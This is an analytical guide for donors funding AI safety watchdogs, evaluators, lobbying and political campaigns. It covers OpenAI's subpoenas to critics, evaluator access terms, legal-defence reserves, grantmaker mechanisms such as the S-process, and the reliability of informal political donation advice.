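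The terms still give OpenAI a good deal of control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's summary of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

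Anthropic started giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October, and METR will publish the results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this kind of access matters because the Hugging Face attack began long before the stage when outsiders usually test a model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do more of this work, but the timing of the attack supports the argument.

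Before funding an evaluator, a donor can ask to see its agreement with the company and check who chooses the questions, what the company may remove, whether the evaluator can disclose that something is missing, and who can end the arrangement. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that outside inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems despite trade secrets. In those industries, the law gives inspectors their powers. A donor who wants evaluators to have the same legal backing may do better to fund advocates for mandatory audits, a requirement that California's lawmakers cut from SB 53.

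### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Watchdogs that don't depend on a company's permission can still be vulnerable to its legal demands. On 19 August 2025 a man came to Johnston's door with legal documents. OpenAI had subpoenaed both Johnston and The Midas Project as part of its court fight with Musk. At least seven non-profits that had criticised the company received similar demands, including Encode and the San Francisco Foundation.

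OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or other competitors were behind its critics. According to The Decoder, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and that the subpoenas were meant to uncover conflicts of interest. He said it was standard procedure for a sheriff's deputy to deliver them. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only commented on how the bill fitted with other standards.

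Asking Encode about Musk was reasonable, since it had filed a brief supporting him. But the demands also covered all the private communications of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, about SB 53, a bill Musk was not involved in. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reprints Calvin's reply that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it. Calvin thought a subpoena to Encode's office about its funders might have been in good faith, but he saw sending a deputy to his home with broader demands as intimidation.

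Johnston said OpenAI had asked for every text, email and document about its governance and investors, in the "broadest sense permitted". He wrote that if the company had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish", according to Fortune (2025). Kwon suggested that The Midas Project had appeared suddenly around the time of Musk's lawsuit. Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old and had once said Musk ran xAI so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison", Futurism reports.

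Some people who knew OpenAI well also objected. Helen Toner, a former board member, criticised the "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great, and his criticism carries more weight because he still worked there.

OpenAI's legal demands achieved less than the company sought. In August, a judge who had allowed OpenAI to look into Musk's plans for the company said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for. Johnston avoided handing over the full set of documents, at least at first, according to The Verge. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September, and less than five months later The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The subpoenas didn't silence either group, though they may have discouraged people who were thinking of starting a similar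 one.

The lasting damage was that Johnston could not get insurance for legal costs. Every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason. The groups' legal bills are not public, but an invented example gives the scale. If a lawyer charges $700 an hour and spends 80 hours on a reply, the bill is $56,000. A group that spends $200,000 a year and keeps six months of reserves would have less than three months' reserves left after paying it.

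### Reserves, legal defence money and longer grants

A watchdog may need larger reserves than a research group. Six months of spending is a sensible minimum for a group that can expect to keep its donors and stay out of court. A group that investigates companies with large legal budgets probably needs closer to a year of spending, plus enough cash for a first legal bill. US federal courts can order a party that issues an unreasonable subpoena to pay the recipient's costs, but the recipient has to pay its own lawyer until then.

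Donors can also provide the cover that Johnston's insurers wouldn't, for example by promising in advance to pay a group's legal bills up to a fixed amount. Suppose a donor promises up to $100,000 each to seven watchdogs, and each has a 10% chance of needing it in a given year. The expected cost is at most $70,000 a year. But OpenAI's subpoenas reached at least seven groups in one dispute, so the donor would need to be able to pay all $700,000 at once.

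The promise should cover subpoenas as well as lawsuits, because the critics in this case were not being sued. It should also let the group choose its own lawyer and legal strategy. Otherwise a donor who dislikes publicity could press the group to hand over documents that a court might have protected. Donors should assume that a subpoena may also cover their own emails with the group.

Longer grants also help. A watchdog with three years of promised funding can publish a finding that offends a donor's friends without risking next year's salaries. It can also refuse an evaluation if the company's terms are too restrictive. This protection is weaker if the donor can cancel the grant whenever a report causes trouble, so the agreement should allow cancellation only for reasons such as fraud or a change of purpose.

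Redwood's accounts illustrate why reserves matter. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024 and kept working because it had savings. Its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years, which still left enough for more than two years' spending at the 2024 rate. The drop in revenue may look worse than it was, since American non-profits often record a grant covering several years as income in the first year. The article understates Coefficient's total giving more than twentyfold, so a donor should check its figures for Redwood against Redwood's tax returns.

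### Redwood's grant and the price of AI shares

Coefficient awarded Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025. Eight months later, Redwood was investigating the worst publicly known incident at OpenAI. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said such organisations "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He also said that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that philanthropy can develop experts whom regulators later hire.

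The investigation supports Berger's case. Governments had not built an outside team that OpenAI could call on at short notice, and Redwood already had one. But the size of the grant doesn't show what it bought, because one Redwood employee worked on the investigation for six days and the grant was mainly for research on controlling AI systems.

TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", because the next wave of donations will come from shares in the companies that need scrutiny. If a serious accident makes AI shares crash, donors will have less to give just when watchdogs have most to investigate.

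This describes the future better than it describes Redwood's grant, since most of Coefficient's money has come from a fortune made at Facebook, but the danger is still real. A watchdog with a budget of $4 million might get half of it from donors who give away a tenth of their AI shares each year. If the shares lost half their value, the watchdog would lose $1 million, a quarter of its income. Anthropic's shares lost about a fifth of their value between their first morning of trading and 23 November, without any such accident.

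A donor with AI shares can remove much of this risk by promising a fixed dollar amount and selling enough shares at the start to cover it. The watchdog should immediately sell any shares it receives. These steps protect its budget for the length of the grant, though not the renewal, and keep its savings from shrinking when it publishes a damaging finding.

METR's supporters show that a watchdog can find other money. They include The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR refuses donations from staff at the leading AI companies, so a fall in those companies' shares would affect it less directly. Smaller watchdogs may find these donors harder to reach, which makes a modest gift from someone whose wealth doesn't depend on AI especially useful to them.

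## Giving through grantmakers and pooled funds

Most donors don't have time to check a lobbyist's record or an evaluator's contract with OpenAI, but they can rely on people who assess groups for a living. Some grantmakers only advise, and the donor approves each gift. Others combine many people's money in pooled funds and choose the recipients themselves.

Donors mainly benefit from the grantmaker's information. Large funders see budgets, plans and failures that groups wouldn't show a stranger, and they can follow their earlier grants for years. Delegating can also make a rich donor's life easier. Zvi Mowshowitz says Jaan Tallinn created the Survival and Flourishing Fund largely so that he could truthfully tell people he didn't control the decisions. Otherwise he would have had to wonder whether everyone he talked to wanted money.

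In return, donors accept the grantmaker's priorities, often without seeing the reasoning behind them. For example, a donor who shares Michael Dickens's favourable view of protest groups would find that most professional funders give those groups little money.

The table shows the size of some of these funders. The figures come from the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest, and are partly guesses.

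| Funder | Staff working on AI safety | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 70 | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | 13 | $60 million | $350 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 8 | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 8 | $35 million | $30 million |
| Manifund | 1 | $6 million | $6 million |

Coefficient's 2025 figure covers only its published grants. Longview's 2026 figure assumes that the organisation directs as much money in the second half of the year as in the first.

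### How Coefficient and Longview choose and advise

Coefficient's staff find grants in three ways, according to its May 2026 hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. They assess and often reshape proposals, and they renew and expand earlier grants. They also decide what the field is missing, look for someone to start it, and help that person set it up. This third way takes far more staff time per dollar, but Coefficient has moved towards it because it gets no good applications for many of the projects it wants. Those projects include a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialist auditors, so some future watchdogs may exist because a grantmaker planned them. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* adds policy advocacy in countries that the field has neglected.

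Outside donors can get advice from the same staff if they plan to give at least $250,000 a year. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving offers them a list of recommended grants every quarter or year, chosen to suit their interests, and help assessing groups they have found themselves. At the time, it was advising more than 20 individuals.

These donors usually give in their own names, which helps politically. A conservative group gains credibility from recognisably conservative donors, and a group working on European policy gains it from European donors. A pooled fund would hide those differences between donors.

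Longview, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, also works mainly as an adviser, designing giving strategies and recommending grants. One of its pooled funds, the Emerging Challenges Fund, looks for projects whose route to impact is easy to explain to a wide range of donors. This suits a fund with many contributors, but it puts a lobbying plan at a disadvantage if the plan has to stay confidential or half the contributors would find it objectionable.

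### The shortage of grantmakers

Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient, estimated in 2025 that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient's technical safety team had three grant investigators that November, and Longview had six AI grantmakers. The bulletin's figure of 70 for Coefficient is much higher, probably because it includes staff who don't investigate grants and because the organisation has kept hiring.

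Those three investigators evaluated Coefficient's technical grants for 2025, which totalled more than $140 million, or about $47 million per investigator. The 2024 total was $40 million. Hazell reported that impact per dollar stayed about the same as the total grew. If so, Coefficient had been short of staff rather than good projects. But most of the grants were less than a year old, and their impact was judged by the same people who had made them.

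The hiring post makes the shortage sound even worse, saying that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and that without one the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Anyone advertising a job has an obvious reason to say this. In the comments, the blogger Scott Alexander, who has been a recommender for Tallinn's fund, named five groups, including METR and Palisade Research, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He couldn't see why they still had funding gaps if Coefficient had more money than it could spend.

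Coefficient's reply is useful to any donor who treats the lack of a Coefficient grant as a bad sign. It gave four reasons why a group it likes might still need money:

- The group wants more of its income to come from other funders.
- Its extra work would do some good, but less than Coefficient requires per dollar.
- It has found new uses for money since its last grant, and nobody has had time to look at them.
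- It is waiting in the queue.

The Center for AI Policy received explicit rejections, so none of this helps its case much. But a donor considering another group should ask whether and when it applied to Coefficient, and what answer it got. If the group is still waiting for an answer, its lack of Coefficient funding is hardly evidence against it.

### What the large funders leave out

Good Ventures is a private foundation, so by law it can't pay for election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. Other exclusions are choices. Coefficient Giving says, without explaining why, that some conservative groups doing useful work on AI policy "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures".

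In January 2025 Benjamin Todd listed several kinds of work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. They included many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be conscious, and groups linked to the rationalist community, such as MIRI and the website LessWrong. He also listed many think tanks outside the United States, because they worried about appearing to be influenced by an American funder. Todd guessed that the groups on his list had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money in the field.

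Tallinn's fund has filled some of these gaps. In 2025 it recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, $777,000 for the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and $311,000 for the French watchdog SaferAI, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

These exclusions also change. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, whose money Good Ventures distributes, joined a funding platform run by Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong. That doesn't mean he will fund LessWrong, but a donor who wants to fill a gap on Todd's list should first check that the gap still exists.

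### Are the grants Coefficient passes on two to five times as good?

Coefficient says that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. The comparison is with the weakest grants Good Ventures still makes, not with its average grant. At the low end of that range, $250,000 from an outside donor would do as much good as another $500,000 from Good Ventures.

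One of Coefficient's reasons is that many groups want only a minority of their money to come from Good Ventures. An outside dollar can therefore allow Good Ventures to give another dollar without exceeding that share. But Good Ventures would have spent its dollar on something else. If a dollar does *v* times as much good at the group as in Good Ventures' marginal grants, the outside dollar is worth:

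2*v* − 1

When *v* is 1, the result is also 1, so the match adds nothing. For the result to be 2 to 5, the group must already be 1.5 to 3 times as good as the marginal grant before counting the match.

That is possible. Todd estimated that the groups on his list had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups when they applied to Tallinn's fund. His estimate is rough, but he made it as a recommender who had seen the applications. It supports only part of Coefficient's claim, because groups that Good Ventures won't fund don't get its matching dollar either. For them, Todd's figures support an advantage of 1.5 to 3 times, not 5.

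The advantage may also have changed since October 2025. By May 2026 Coefficient was advising dozens of AI safety funders, some with billions to give, and they may have funded the best grants that Good Ventures leaves out. Against that, Good Ventures' own AI grants were due to grow to about $1 billion in 2026, so its weakest grants may have become weaker. Nobody outside Coefficient can check the figure, because Coefficient has not published the calculation or the recommendations behind it.

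Prospective donors can ask for last year's list of recommendations and the reason Good Ventures passed on each one. A group that needed European donors, or one that already got half its budget from Good Ventures, fits the claim well. If Good Ventures usually passed because it wasn't convinced, donors are mostly being offered grants that it rejected on their merits.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money by a method it calls the S-process, where "S" stands for simulation. It works like this:

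1. The funder chooses between four and twelve people as recommenders. Tallinn had twelve in 2025.
2. For each application, a recommender states how much good the first dollar would do and how that value falls as the group gets more, until extra money is useless.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their figures.
4. The funder rates the recommenders in the same way, stating how much he values the first dollar that each one directs and how quickly that value falls.
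5. Software hands out the budget in small steps. Each step goes to the recommender the funder values most at that point, and then to the group which that recommender values most, given what it has already received.
6. The funder adjusts the results.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes the value curves, the ratings of recommenders and the final adjustments in its own announcement. People who took part in 2021 reported that the steps were $1,000 at the time. The fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* adds that funders always have the final say.

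For example, suppose one recommender has $800,000 to divide between two groups, A and B. The value of each extra dollar falls in a straight line, from 10 to 0 over A's first $1 million and from 6 to 0 over B's first $600,000. The first $400,000 all goes to A, because its next dollar is worth more than 6 until then. After that the next dollar is worth the same to both groups, so the steps alternate and each group gets half of the remaining $400,000. A ends up with $600,000 and B with $200,000, and the next dollar would be worth 4 to either.

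This split does about 8% more good, on the recommender's own figures, than giving everything to A or dividing the money equally.

With several recommenders, a group can be funded without a consensus if one of them is enthusiastic about it. If Tallinn gave $400,000 each to this recommender and to another who cared only about group C, then A and C would get $400,000 each and B would get nothing. C would be funded even if the first recommender thought it worthless. This helps unusual groups that a committee would turn down.

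In 2025 the recommenders worked in three teams, which the fund calls tracks: a main track of six people, and two tracks of three people each with a special interest in freedom and fairness. The fund also added a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's values. The table shows where the money for four groups came from.

| Group | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
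| AI Policy Institute | $958,000 | $584,000 | $0 | $93,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 | $1,133,000 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| Encode | $12,000 | $504,000 | $0 | $0 | $516,000 |

Encode got almost all of its money from three of the twelve people, but that doesn't prove the others disliked it. Once the freedom track had funded most of what Encode needed, everybody valued another dollar to Encode less, and the main track's money went elsewhere.

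One weakness of the method is that it can reward groups for asking for more. In 2021 the software assumed by default that the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the most a group could usefully spend. If group B in the example persuades the recommender that it could use $1.2 million instead of $600,000, its share rises from $200,000 to about $267,000, even though its first dollar is still worth 6 and its best project hasn't improved.

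Recommenders can also try to save their own budget by understating the value of a group they expect others to fund. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that this is hard to do without others noticing.

Lack of time is probably the bigger problem. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications left after a first filter, while the fund expects each recommender to work about 30 hours. Spread evenly, that is about nine minutes per application. He spends well over 30 hours and already knew many of the applicants, but he still felt the process "was clearly breaking down". A round also takes six to eight months, although early "speculation grants" reach most successful applicants sooner.

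Donors who don't want to take part can still use the results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows what the recommenders would have done with more money. With another $15 million, METR would have received an extra $1.21 million and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund an extra $840,000. This is free advice from twelve people who had read the applications. But the recommenders had less reason to think hard about money they wouldn't be handing out, and the groups' finances have changed since.

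### A shared platform for smaller funders

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, opened a version of the S-process to other donors in July 2026. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) invites anyone with a substantial chance of giving at least $50,000 in a round to join, and plans a round every three months. Donors can see the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit money. The platform also handles grants to 501(c)(4)s, which many pooled funds avoid.

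When two funders want to support the same group, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would give up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. This removes much of each funder's incentive to wait for the other to pay.

The platform charges 3% on top of each grant, and an evaluator gets another 2% of money given on their advice. Habryka suggests that donors spend about 10 hours deciding which evaluators to trust, or about 50 if they want to pick groups themselves. On a gift of $100,000, following an evaluator costs $2,000 and saves about 40 hours, or about $50 for each hour saved. That is cheap if the evaluator's advice is good. But evaluators earn more when donors give more on their advice, so they have a reason to sound confident.

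### Regranting and donor lotteries

In a regranting programme, a funder gives chosen individuals a budget and lets them make grants on their own. Manifund, which works this way, made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000. It can pay within days. In early 2025 it offered to set up a new regrantor for anyone giving more than $50,000 a year.

Fast, small grants suit a new watchdog that needs three months' salary to show what it can do. The danger is that nobody stops a regrantor from funding a friend or a bad idea. Lightcone Commons has a partial remedy. If a regrantor gives a project $10,000 and the next full round also backs it, the first $10,000 from the round goes back into the regrantor's budget. A regrantor whose choices don't convince other people eventually runs out of money.

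Zvi Mowshowitz thought regranting groups were the wrong choice for Tallinn's fund, which had its own recommenders, but a reasonable one for small donors who don't want to do much research.

A donor lottery saves research time without handing the decision to a professional. If twenty people each put in $10,000, one of them, drawn at random, decides where the whole $200,000 goes. Each has a 5% chance of directing $200,000, so on average each directs $10,000. Only the winner has to do the research, so if it takes 50 hours per person, the lottery saves the group 950 hours. The winner also has enough money at stake to take the job seriously.

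The drawback is that the other nineteen donors may strongly dislike the winner's choice. A charity usually holds the money, so the winner can't spend it on elections either. A lottery still has an advantage over a pooled fund for someone with $10,000 and unusual views on AI policy, because the winner doesn't have to persuade anyone.

### Expertise and correlated mistakes

Letting a specialist decide makes sense if the specialist is much better at it, but when everybody uses the same specialists, their mistakes affect the whole field. Coefficient, for example, admits it was slow to act on its view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and says it is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, an independent pooled fund, was already paying for some of that work.

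Giving through more funders helps only if they think differently. In 2024 Tallinn's fund gave $522,000 to Longview and $530,000 to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The AI Risk Mitigation Fund then joined Tallinn and Moskovitz in the first round of Lightcone Commons. Coefficient sends some of its donors to Longview, and Mowshowitz evaluates for both Tallinn's fund and Lightcone Commons. A donor who divides a gift among four of these funds may therefore still be relying on the opinions of the same few people.

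Several independent funders can miss fewer good groups than one more skilled grantmaker, but they can also fund more bad ones. In a hypothetical example, a skilled grantmaker who is the only funder rejects 30% of good groups and funds 10% of bad ones. Three less skilled funders, who don't consult one another, then replace that grantmaker, and each rejects 50% of good groups and funds 30% of bad ones. Only 12.5% of good groups now get nothing, but about 66% of bad groups get money from at least one funder.

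Whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage a bad group can do. A poor watchdog mostly wastes its grant, since anyone can check what it publishes. A clumsy lobbying group can turn lawmakers against the whole cause, so expert screening matters more there, but Jason Green-Lowe found that grantmakers lacked political experience. A donor who wants to fund lobbying through an adviser should ask who will assess the group, and whether that person has ever worked in a legislature or tried to get a bill passed.

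## Using informal donor advice

Professional grantmakers mostly avoid election campaigns because charitable money can't pay for them. Individuals without a fund or firm now advise donors on campaign donations. They publish recommendations under their own names, answer questions in comment threads and send longer lists to donors in private.

### How the advice reaches donors

The best-known example is Eric Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), published on 20 October, the day Bores announced his run for Congress. It urged readers to give that day because campaigns publicise their first-day totals. Neyman thought Bores had a 20% chance of winning, and estimated that raising it by one percentage point would cost $85,000 that day or $105,000 later in the year. He planned to give the legal maximum of $7,000. Two days later he made a similar case for Scott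 Wiener in *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* (2025), apologising for any sloppiness because he had written it in under 24 hours.

Comment threads can also influence donations. On 1 October 2025, a donor who posts as Eevee asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, which 501(c)(4)s would make the best use of extra money. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch and now researches donation opportunities, replied that he felt good about the AI Policy Network and the Secure AI Project. He added that some gifts to politicians and PACs seemed five times as impactful as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s, and he invited US permanent residents who could give at least $20,000 to message him.

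By November, Neyman, Stein-Perlman and a few others were working in their spare time on a guide to the best uses of money for the long-term future. They did not publish it. In *My working group on the best donation opportunities* (2025), Neyman asked donors with more than $30,000 a year to email him for the group's views.

Jeff Kaufman's giving shows how such advice spreads by referral. In *Coming Around To Political Donations* (2026), Kaufman writes that he read Neyman's analysis, talked to friends and spoke briefly with Bores before donating. He later gave to several other candidates whom some combination of Neyman's group, the Secure AI Project and politically minded friends recommended. He now thinks political gifts should be his main form of giving, because rich donors face the same caps as he does and charitable money can't go to candidates.

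Other writers pass recommendations along in public. The blogger Ozy Brennan's *Donation recommendations for effective altruists (July 2026)* (2026) lists candidates, and giving the legal maximum to all of them would cost $64,000. Brennan took most of the names from another newsletter, Slow Boring, and referred Republicans worried about AI to the AI Policy Network for suggestions.

### Why much of it stays private

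Some of the reasons are good. For example, people speak more frankly about a company or a colleague when nobody will quote them. In *All of Zach Stein-Perlman's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his forum posts, Stein-Perlman wrote that a few people in Washington and the EU had told him Anthropic opposed regulation more firmly in private than in public. He asked them to say so on the record, and they declined. Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53, and an outsider can't tell whether the private account was right or is still current. A donor choosing between groups that work with Anthropic would still want to hear it.

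Political sensitivity also limits what advisers can publish. When Neyman compared Bores with other political opportunities, he said he could describe few of them because most were sensitive. He did say that the next best ones aimed to build relationships with sitting members of Congress. A public post saying that donors were paying for such a relationship could easily end it.

Speed also matters, because an adviser who has a day to judge a campaign may have time to email twenty donors but not to write something fit for strangers to read. Neyman said existing organisations could not have done his group's work because they vet grants slowly and mostly avoid politics, partly for legal reasons.

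Opponents can also read public advice. If advisers announced in January that a particular primary was cheap to win, Leading the Future could have bought advertising there in February. This justifies keeping the list private before an election, but it is a poor reason to do so afterwards.

### What donors lose

Neyman's public recommendation got several outside checks. One reader compared his estimate with the sums that House members typically raise and judged it broadly reasonable. Another went through Bores's social media and found comments that seemed to welcome a race to build AI, which would matter to any donor who wants a halt. Outsiders can't check a private recommendation, such as the working group's guide, in this way.

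Comment threads contain bad advice too, but other people can object to it, whereas a donor who gets the same advice by private message may hear no objection. One commenter on *Coming Around To Political Donations*, on the website LessWrong, suggested telling a politician that a group of friends would donate if he backed a particular bill, and having a lobbyist find wording that was not a threat or a bribe. Explicitly trading money for a vote is a federal crime. A second commenter doubted that lobbying worked like this, and a third pointed out that if they could buy a politician, much richer people could too.

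Failed picks are easier to overlook when the list is private. One publicly known failure is Carrick Flynn, who ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 with strong support from effective altruists. Kaufman gave to him six days after deciding the case was good, and Flynn lost, "not for lack of funding". Kaufman concluded that he should check early whether a candidate appeals to voters, for instance by having won a local election. Bores, a sitting state legislator, passed that test and also lost, in June 2026. A loss doesn't show that a 20% estimate was wrong, so a donor needs to see many of an adviser's estimates together to judge them.

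Private advice also favours groups that the advisers already know. Stein-Perlman recommended the Secure AI Project as a place to give, and the Secure AI Project helped recommend candidates to Kaufman. The AI Policy Network likewise appears both as a recipient and as a source of names. Both groups may deserve the support. But private advice has no application form or deadline, and a new group without these connections may never learn that anyone considered it.

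In June 2026 someone offered Kaufman's readers a form that donors could use to sign up for political recommendations, and one reader asked why it required a phone number and a professional reference. Vetting may keep opponents and journalists off the list, but it also keeps out sceptical strangers, who would be the most likely to find mistakes.

An error in informal advice can affect many donors at once. The $186,000 that Bores received from Anthropic employees must have come from at least 27 people, because each could give no more than $7,000. Some of them would surely have given without any post. But to the extent that they relied on Neyman's estimate, a mistake in it would have affected all their decisions.

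Hearing several people recommend a candidate can make a donation look like a safer bet than it is, because they may have influenced one another. Neyman's post thanked Stein-Perlman for his comments, and the two were soon working together. Kaufman had read Neyman. Another appeal, *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, later used prediction markets to put Bores's chance at 41%. A donor who saw all of these might count four separate endorsements. Only the market price seemed independent of Neyman, and even that may have reflected bets by people who had read him.

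### The claim that political gifts do five times as much good

Stein-Perlman published no calculation for his fivefold claim and didn't name the politicians or PACs he meant. He made the claim almost three weeks before Bores entered the race. Another writer later repeated it in a guide for donors, saying they had not verified it but thought it could be true. The writer also took Meta's $65 million for super PACs as a sign that political giving works, but the spending shows only that Meta expected it to work.

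The claim is easy to confuse with other multiples from the same small circle.

| Gift | Multiple | Compared with | Published support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some politicians and PACs (Stein-Perlman, October 2025) | 5 | The best 501(c)(4)s | None |
| A candidate's own campaign (*Considerations around career costs of political donations*, October 2025) | More than 5 | Outside groups backing the same candidate | Short explanation, no model |
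| The group's unpublished picks (Stein-Perlman, December 2025) | About 4 | Charities such as METR and The Midas Project | None |
| Bores's campaign (Neyman, December 2025) | About 25 | Charities such as the Long-Term Future Fund | A model of the gift to Bores, none of the charities |

The second row comes from *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025), which Stein-Perlman posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The third comes from a note in which Stein-Perlman labels the figure "according to me". Neyman adds that the fourth row's figure would be only about 10 for a donor who cares solely about preventing AI systems from seizing control.

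The gap between 25 and 10 comes from Neyman's view of the future, not from anything about elections. He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 75%, and the chance that the future then goes extremely well at 20%. On those figures, raising the second chance by one percentage point is worth almost four times as much as raising the first by one point (0.75 ÷ 0.2 = 3.75). He thinks Bores would help with both. The figure of 25 is therefore unsuitable for a donor who doesn't share these beliefs.

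Neyman's model is the closest thing to published support for the fivefold claim. He estimated a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes. At $300 each, 1,000 more votes would cost $300,000, or about $190,000 per percentage point added to his chance of winning. Neyman halved this for gifts made in 2025, because early money attracts endorsements, then added a little for the opposing spending it might provoke, which gave $105,000 per point.

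To compare this with lobbying for a bill, a donor needs two ratios:

multiple = (value of the seat ÷ value of the bill) × (cost of a point on the bill ÷ cost of a point on the election)

Suppose the best 501(c)(4) can raise a safety bill's chance of passing by one percentage point for $2 million. Raising Bores's chance of winning by a point is then 19 times cheaper, and the fivefold claim holds if having him in Congress is worth about a quarter as much as passing the bill. If the group can raise the bill's chances by a point for $600,000, having him in Congress has to be worth almost 90% as much. These lobbying costs are invented, and Stein-Perlman hasn't published his own estimates.

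Neyman tried to estimate the value of the seat. He guessed that wise decisions by the US government would make an existential catastrophe five percentage points less likely than unwise ones, that Congress accounts for a tenth of those decisions, and that Bores would make Congress 2% better. He doubled the result because Bores might later hold a higher office, for instance with a 4% chance of becoming a senator. This gives 5% × 10% × 2% × 2, a reduction in risk of one in 5,000. Each step is debatable. If Bores made Congress only 0.5% better as a first-term member, the estimated reduction would be a quarter as large.

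The election estimate is fragile too. Neyman started with a rule of thumb of $100 per vote, for which he said he had no good source, and tripled it to $300 for an expensive district. If a vote costs $600 and early money has no special value, a multiple of 5 falls to 1.25.

The legal cap further lowers the average value per dollar for the donors Stein-Perlman invited, because someone with $20,000 can give only $7,000 to the best candidate. Neyman rated Wiener about 75% as good as Bores, and other candidates between a half and a tenth as good. If a dollar to Bores were worth 5, a donor who gave $7,000 to each of them and $6,000 to a third candidate would average between 3.2 and 3.8. A donor comparing these gifts with a charity should also subtract the value of the lost tax deduction.

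A more general reason to discount large multiples is that anyone who searches for outliers using rough estimates will also find their own largest mistakes. If an adviser rates twenty equally good gifts and each rating is as likely to be five times too high as five times too low, the top one will almost certainly look five times better than it is. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), Stein-Perlman advises a new grantmaker that most of the value lies in finding projects many times better than the usual standard. That is probably right if such projects exist, but looking for them with rough estimates makes this error likely.

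None of this shows the claim is false. Each donor can give a candidate only a few thousand dollars, and the big foundations can't make up the difference, so good opportunities could easily remain open. It seems fair to estimate that an early gift to a promising primary candidate is one to five times as good as a gift to a strong 501(c)(4). The top figure alone isn't a good enough reason for a donor to accept a public record of the gift and lose a tax deduction.

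### What a public gift can cost a career

All these advisers warn that campaign donations are public and could keep a donor out of a government job. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* covers this risk most fully and draws on consultations with about seven people in policy. The risk depends mainly on the kind of job.

About 4,000 federal jobs are political appointments, and the White House screens candidates for loyalty. The post reports that one person lost a fairly important appointment because of a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton made years earlier. The other 2.4 million or so jobs are in the civil service, where the law forbids hiring by political affiliation. The Trump administration may be doing it anyway, though the author had heard no comparable story about a civil service job. The post estimates that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats makes it about 20% harder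 to get a civil service job, and that donations hardly matter for technical roles. About 50,000 jobs are in a new class between the two, with weaker protection against partisan screening.

The post offers a quiz to identify people who should not give to Democrats because they would be unusually valuable in a Republican administration. A security clearance adds 4 points and leading an organisation adds 3, while a past gift to Clinton, Joe Biden or Kamala Harris subtracts 2. The post advises anyone who scores at least 11 not to give to Democrats. The weights are one person's judgement, and reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether the same item was too strict or too lax. The post also advises people who would give less than $500 a year to politics not to give at all, since even a tiny gift can count against them.

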